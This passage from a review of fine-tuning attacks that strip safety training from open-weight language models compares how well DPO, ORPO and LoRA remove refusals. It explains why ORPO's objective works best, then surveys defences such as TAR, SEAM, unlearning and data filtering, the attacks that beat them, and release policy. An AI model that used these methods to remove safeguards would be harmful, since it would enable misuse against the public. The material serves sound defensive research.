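| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The paper describes DPO's performance inconsistently. Its main findings put DPO in a "second tier" with LoRA, which an appendix says scored 0.48 to 0.59, but its analysis of dataset size calls DPO "largely ineffective" regardless of the amount of data. The detailed scores average 0.42, below the stated range (leaving out Gemma 2 would bring the average to 0.48). The rise from 0.29 to 0.42 is real but small, and DPO fell far short of LoRA on three of the four models. Unlike Yi and colleagues' 13B models, these models kept their abilities, averaging 75.7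 on four general tests after DPO, compared with 74.7 before.

ORPO was the most effective method on average, and its objective suggests why. It adds a preference term to the supervised loss:

L_ORPO = L_supervised(y⁺) + λ L_preference(y⁺, y⁻).

The preference term, weighted by λ, falls as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. An answer with probability p has odds p/(1 − p). Because the supervised term rewards every token of the harmful answer, making refusals less likely isn't enough to achieve a low ORPO loss.

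Most of ORPO's lead comes from Gemma 2. On the other three models its average is 0.74, slightly below LoRA's 0.76. None of the four light supervised methods took Gemma 2 above 0.11, whereas ORPO took it to 0.80. Zhang and colleagues write that only ORPO was effective on this model, but in their own check, supervised training of all the weights reached 0.51. Why Gemma 2 resisted the light methods better than full supervised training is unknown, because the developers haven't published the details of their safety training data.

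Zhang and colleagues looked for a mechanism using the logit lens, which shows the words a model would produce if processing stopped at an intermediate layer. On one harmful prompt, the later layers of the unaltered Gemma 2 yielded words of apology, and much of that pattern remained after LoRA. After DPO, the later layers yielded hesitant words instead of apologies, but still no answer. After ORPO, they yielded words on the harmful topic. This fits the difference between the DPO and ORPO objectives, although a single prompt can only illustrate it.

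DPO can be effective against some models, whether or not the preferences are inverted. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that it sharply reduced refusals in several newer models.

### Restoring safety after an attack

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the altered versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, a process they call realignment. DPO did better here than the other methods. On Llama 3.1, it generally reduced unsafe answers the most, except in versions altered with LoRA or its memory-saving variant QLoRA, but it also reduced the model's general abilities the most. When an attack had changed Gemma 2 only slightly, further safety training with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made the model less safe.

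Zhang and colleagues attribute the change in DPO's performance between attack and repair to the data. An attacker's pairs set a harmful answer against a stock refusal, so a model can lower the loss by suppressing a few familiar phrases. Public safety datasets contain more varied pairs, in which one answer may be only somewhat safer than the other. They argue that imitating such answers teaches surface wording, while comparing them teaches a more general preference for safety. The explanation is plausible, but attack and repair differed in both their data and their starting models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

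They then alternated attack and repair on Llama 3.1 for five rounds, using ORPO for both. In one version, the repair used the attacker's pairs with the labels swapped back. This restored safety better than either public dataset but didn't return the model to its original state. Over successive rounds, the number of unsafe answers after an attack fell, and the number remaining after a repair rose.

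## What the results mean for releasing model weights

Yi and colleagues don't argue against releasing model weights. They credit open-weight models with making research more transparent and letting people adapt models to their own tasks. Outsiders could not have run their retraining experiments on Llama2-Chat without its weights.

After an internal review, the team kept its code private, offering it only to researchers who explain their purpose and pass vetting. This probably slowed attackers very little, because the methods are standard fine-tuning with different data and other teams had already published similar attacks. The paper proposes no defence and lists that as a limitation. It suggests future work on tracing how people use open-weight models and on erasing harmful knowledge from the models.

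### Why tracing misses private use

One way to trace a model is to watermark it, so that its output carries a hidden signal that a detector can recognise. This could help identify the source of large numbers of fake posts. But the detector needs text to examine, and it gets none if someone runs the model on their own computer and only reads the answers there. Yi and colleagues therefore expect tracing to work only against public misuse. They add that nobody had yet shown watermarks to be effective on large language models.

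Users can also remove some of these signals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that many watermarks come from a special procedure for choosing words, which anyone running the model can switch off. Watermarks built into the weights are harder to remove. Other techniques compare two models' weights to work out whether one descends from the other, which could help a hosting site recognise altered copies.

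### Training a model to resist changes

Erasing harmful knowledge would also protect against private misuse, because the model would have less to reveal. One approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model to forget a chosen topic. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods.

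Other researchers try to make safety training itself harder to undo. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer rehearses the attack before releasing the model. Each round simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how the attacked model behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. With θ for the weights, TAR minimises

L_TAR(θ) = E[ L_refuse( attack(θ) ) ],

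where E is the average over a set of simulated attacks. In practice L_refuse is the DPO loss with the refusal marked as preferred, calculated on the attacked weights instead of the original ones. A second term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text. The developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and Casper and colleagues point out that defences of this type train against only a narrow range.

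Self-destructing training (SEAM) aims to make a harmful model useless. It works with gradients, which give the direction in which a change to the weights raises a loss fastest. If g_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones, SEAM trains the model to minimise

cos(g_h, g_b) = g_h · g_b / ( |g_h| |g_b| ).

A small step of harmful fine-tuning, of size η, moves the weights by −ηg_h. This changes the loss on ordinary answers by about

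−η g_h · g_b = −η |g_h| |g_b| cos(g_h, g_b).

If the cosine is negative, the change is positive, so a step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. The attacker in Yi and colleagues' threat model wants a model that is both harmful and useful, and SEAM makes those two aims conflict. Llama2-Chat 13B ended up in a similar state by accident after training on inverted preferences. But the formula holds only for small steps, so SEAM works only if the conflict persists as the weights move further from their starting point.

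In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past both defences without fine-tuning. Attack success rates ranged from 16% to 96%, depending on the model and the test. They attribute the attacks' success to harmful knowledge from pre-training that the defences had not removed.

Defences against fine-tuning also tend to look stronger in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. Casper and colleagues write that such papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best one withstood several hundred training steps. A single step can use many examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Defences that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning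 can undo any safeguard, so developers can only try to make the attack more expensive.

### Keeping hazardous text out of pre-training

Developers can act earlier by filtering hazardous text out of the pre-training data, so that an attacker has less knowledge to reactivate. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text relevant to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, and the resulting models withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most durable defences available and say it does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues, in a review that shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, add that the filter removed many harmless documents.

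Filtering training data could make the cheapest form of reverse alignment, training only on the openings of answers, much less useful. This method worked on Llama2-Chat 7B because the model could supply the rest of the answer. A model trained on filtered data would lack some of that material, so the attacker would have to find it and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of an obstacle this is. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the protection may depend mostly on how hard the missing material is to get.

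A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, a model that knew little about biological threats could answer questions about them when its prompt included a text containing the answer. A model with a search tool might find such texts itself, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model searches as well without background knowledge as with it.

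The benefit of filtering also depends on the type of harm. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific or technical field, and that it does little to stop a model from producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Many of the prompts in Yi and colleagues' tests concern hate speech, scams or misinformation, which require little specialist knowledge, so a filter for dangerous biology would leave most of those results unchanged. Cybersecurity poses a different problem because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

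### Testing what an attacker could make

Because none of these defences is reliable, developers need to know what their model could do after an attack. For earlier open-weight releases, they usually estimated harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous an expert could make it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

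The team first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. The team then trained further versions on biology and cybersecurity tasks to make them as capable as possible in those fields.

Refusal rates are a poor guide to this risk. On one biology test with open-ended questions, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version with extra biology training scored above human experts. The model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

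Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was also weaker than o3 in cybersecurity.

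OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both fields. A model rates "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The gpt-oss study didn't give the rival open-weight models the same harmful fine-tuning, so its comparison understates what an attacker could get from them. Correcting this would make gpt-oss look less exceptional, which supports the conclusion that its release added little risk. But it would also show that the models already available were more dangerous than their scores suggest. Tse and colleagues also point out that a series of releases can greatly increase risk even if each one adds little.

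The study also offers some evidence on filtering training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training, which it hadn't done for its closed model o4-mini. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. This is a weak test of filtering, because halving the amount of text still leaves plenty to learn from, though Casper and colleagues count the result as a failure of filtering.

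Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. The Chinese developer Z.AI launched the 320-billion-parameter model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-developed, present this as an example of careful release but don't say whether the evaluation included harmful fine-tuning.

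The journalists Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 also came with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, though critics say these are harder to enforce after release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in September Anthropic, which develops closed models, tested GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed and found that it complied with every harmful request in one set. In the same research, GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Removing the refusals from a model this capable matters more than removing them from Llama2-Chat 7B.

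### Altered models in circulation

People who want a model without safety training can often download one instead of making it themselves. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

That figure includes models whose makers edited the weights directly, without fine-tuning, so it isn't a count of reverse-aligned models alone. It also doesn't measure how many people use the models, how well they work or what they are for. But it does show that Yi and colleagues' threat model, in which attackers do their own fine-tuning, is too narrow. As Tse and colleagues note, one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. Running the largest models still takes expensive hardware, which limits who can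 use altered versions of them.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses requests isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October the site took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. Similar models remained, and the company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

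Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing altered models on a mass scale is a further step. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safety training, replied that an altered model merely answers questions and needn't serve a harmful purpose. Both claims can be true, because most downloads could be harmless while easy access still helps the few people who intend harm and lack the skill to alter a model.

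### The dispute over release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, but says the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Tse and colleagues give examples of these benefits: researchers can study a model's internal workings, hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can keep it on their own machines, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that its developer never tuned for their language.

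*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models could make things worse. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the processors that advanced AI needs. For many of the other countries, downloading a trained model is one of the few ways to control an AI system locally. If governments restrict access without providing an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels and foreign providers that are harder to oversee.

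Much of Gomes's evidence for this shift concerns the smuggling of AI chips and employees' use of banned chatbots. Those cases show that people evade restrictions, but they don't show what would happen if developers stopped releasing the weights of their most capable models, because people can't smuggle a model that its developer has kept secure.

Gomes also points out that closed models have the same weakness when their developers sell fine-tuning, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This undercuts any claim that closed models are safe by default, although a provider that hosts the fine-tuning keeps defences that don't apply to a downloaded copy. Gomes proposes building checks into the hardware that runs AI models. These would reach private users but would take years to cover the chips already in use.

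Several proposals offer options between full release and none. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, recommends making a model more widely available only as evidence accumulates that its risks are manageable. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by risk. A developer can release a model's weights fully if the risk remains acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, and if the risk is unacceptable, it should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test a model under harmful fine-tuning before any open-weight release.

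Reverse alignment makes the first of these conditions hard to meet for a highly capable model, because refusals count for little in the assessment. Staged release gives defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before everyone has the weights. It protects against later misuse only if the developer is willing to stop when an early stage goes badly. Competition makes developers less willing to stop. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a type of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

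### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act's Code of Practice, which Özcan and colleagues describe as a voluntary guide to compliance, calls for evaluations and adversarial testing of such models, including open-weight ones. How far this addresses reverse alignment depends on whether testers alter the model's weights as well as try hostile prompts.

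The threshold also leaves out small models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training Llama 2 13B took 6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, which is less than 2% of the threshold. Gomes argues that the rules leave a gap for fine-tuning, because under the European Commission's guidelines a person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing safety training takes very little computation. Tse and colleagues describe the test more broadly, as a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under that description, regulators could argue that removing the safeguards from a highly capable model is a significant modification.

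Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the United States had no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models. China's national cybersecurity standards committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules and specify prohibited uses. Even where duties exist, it is often unclear who should be held responsible for harm when one person alters a model, another hosts it and a third misuses it.
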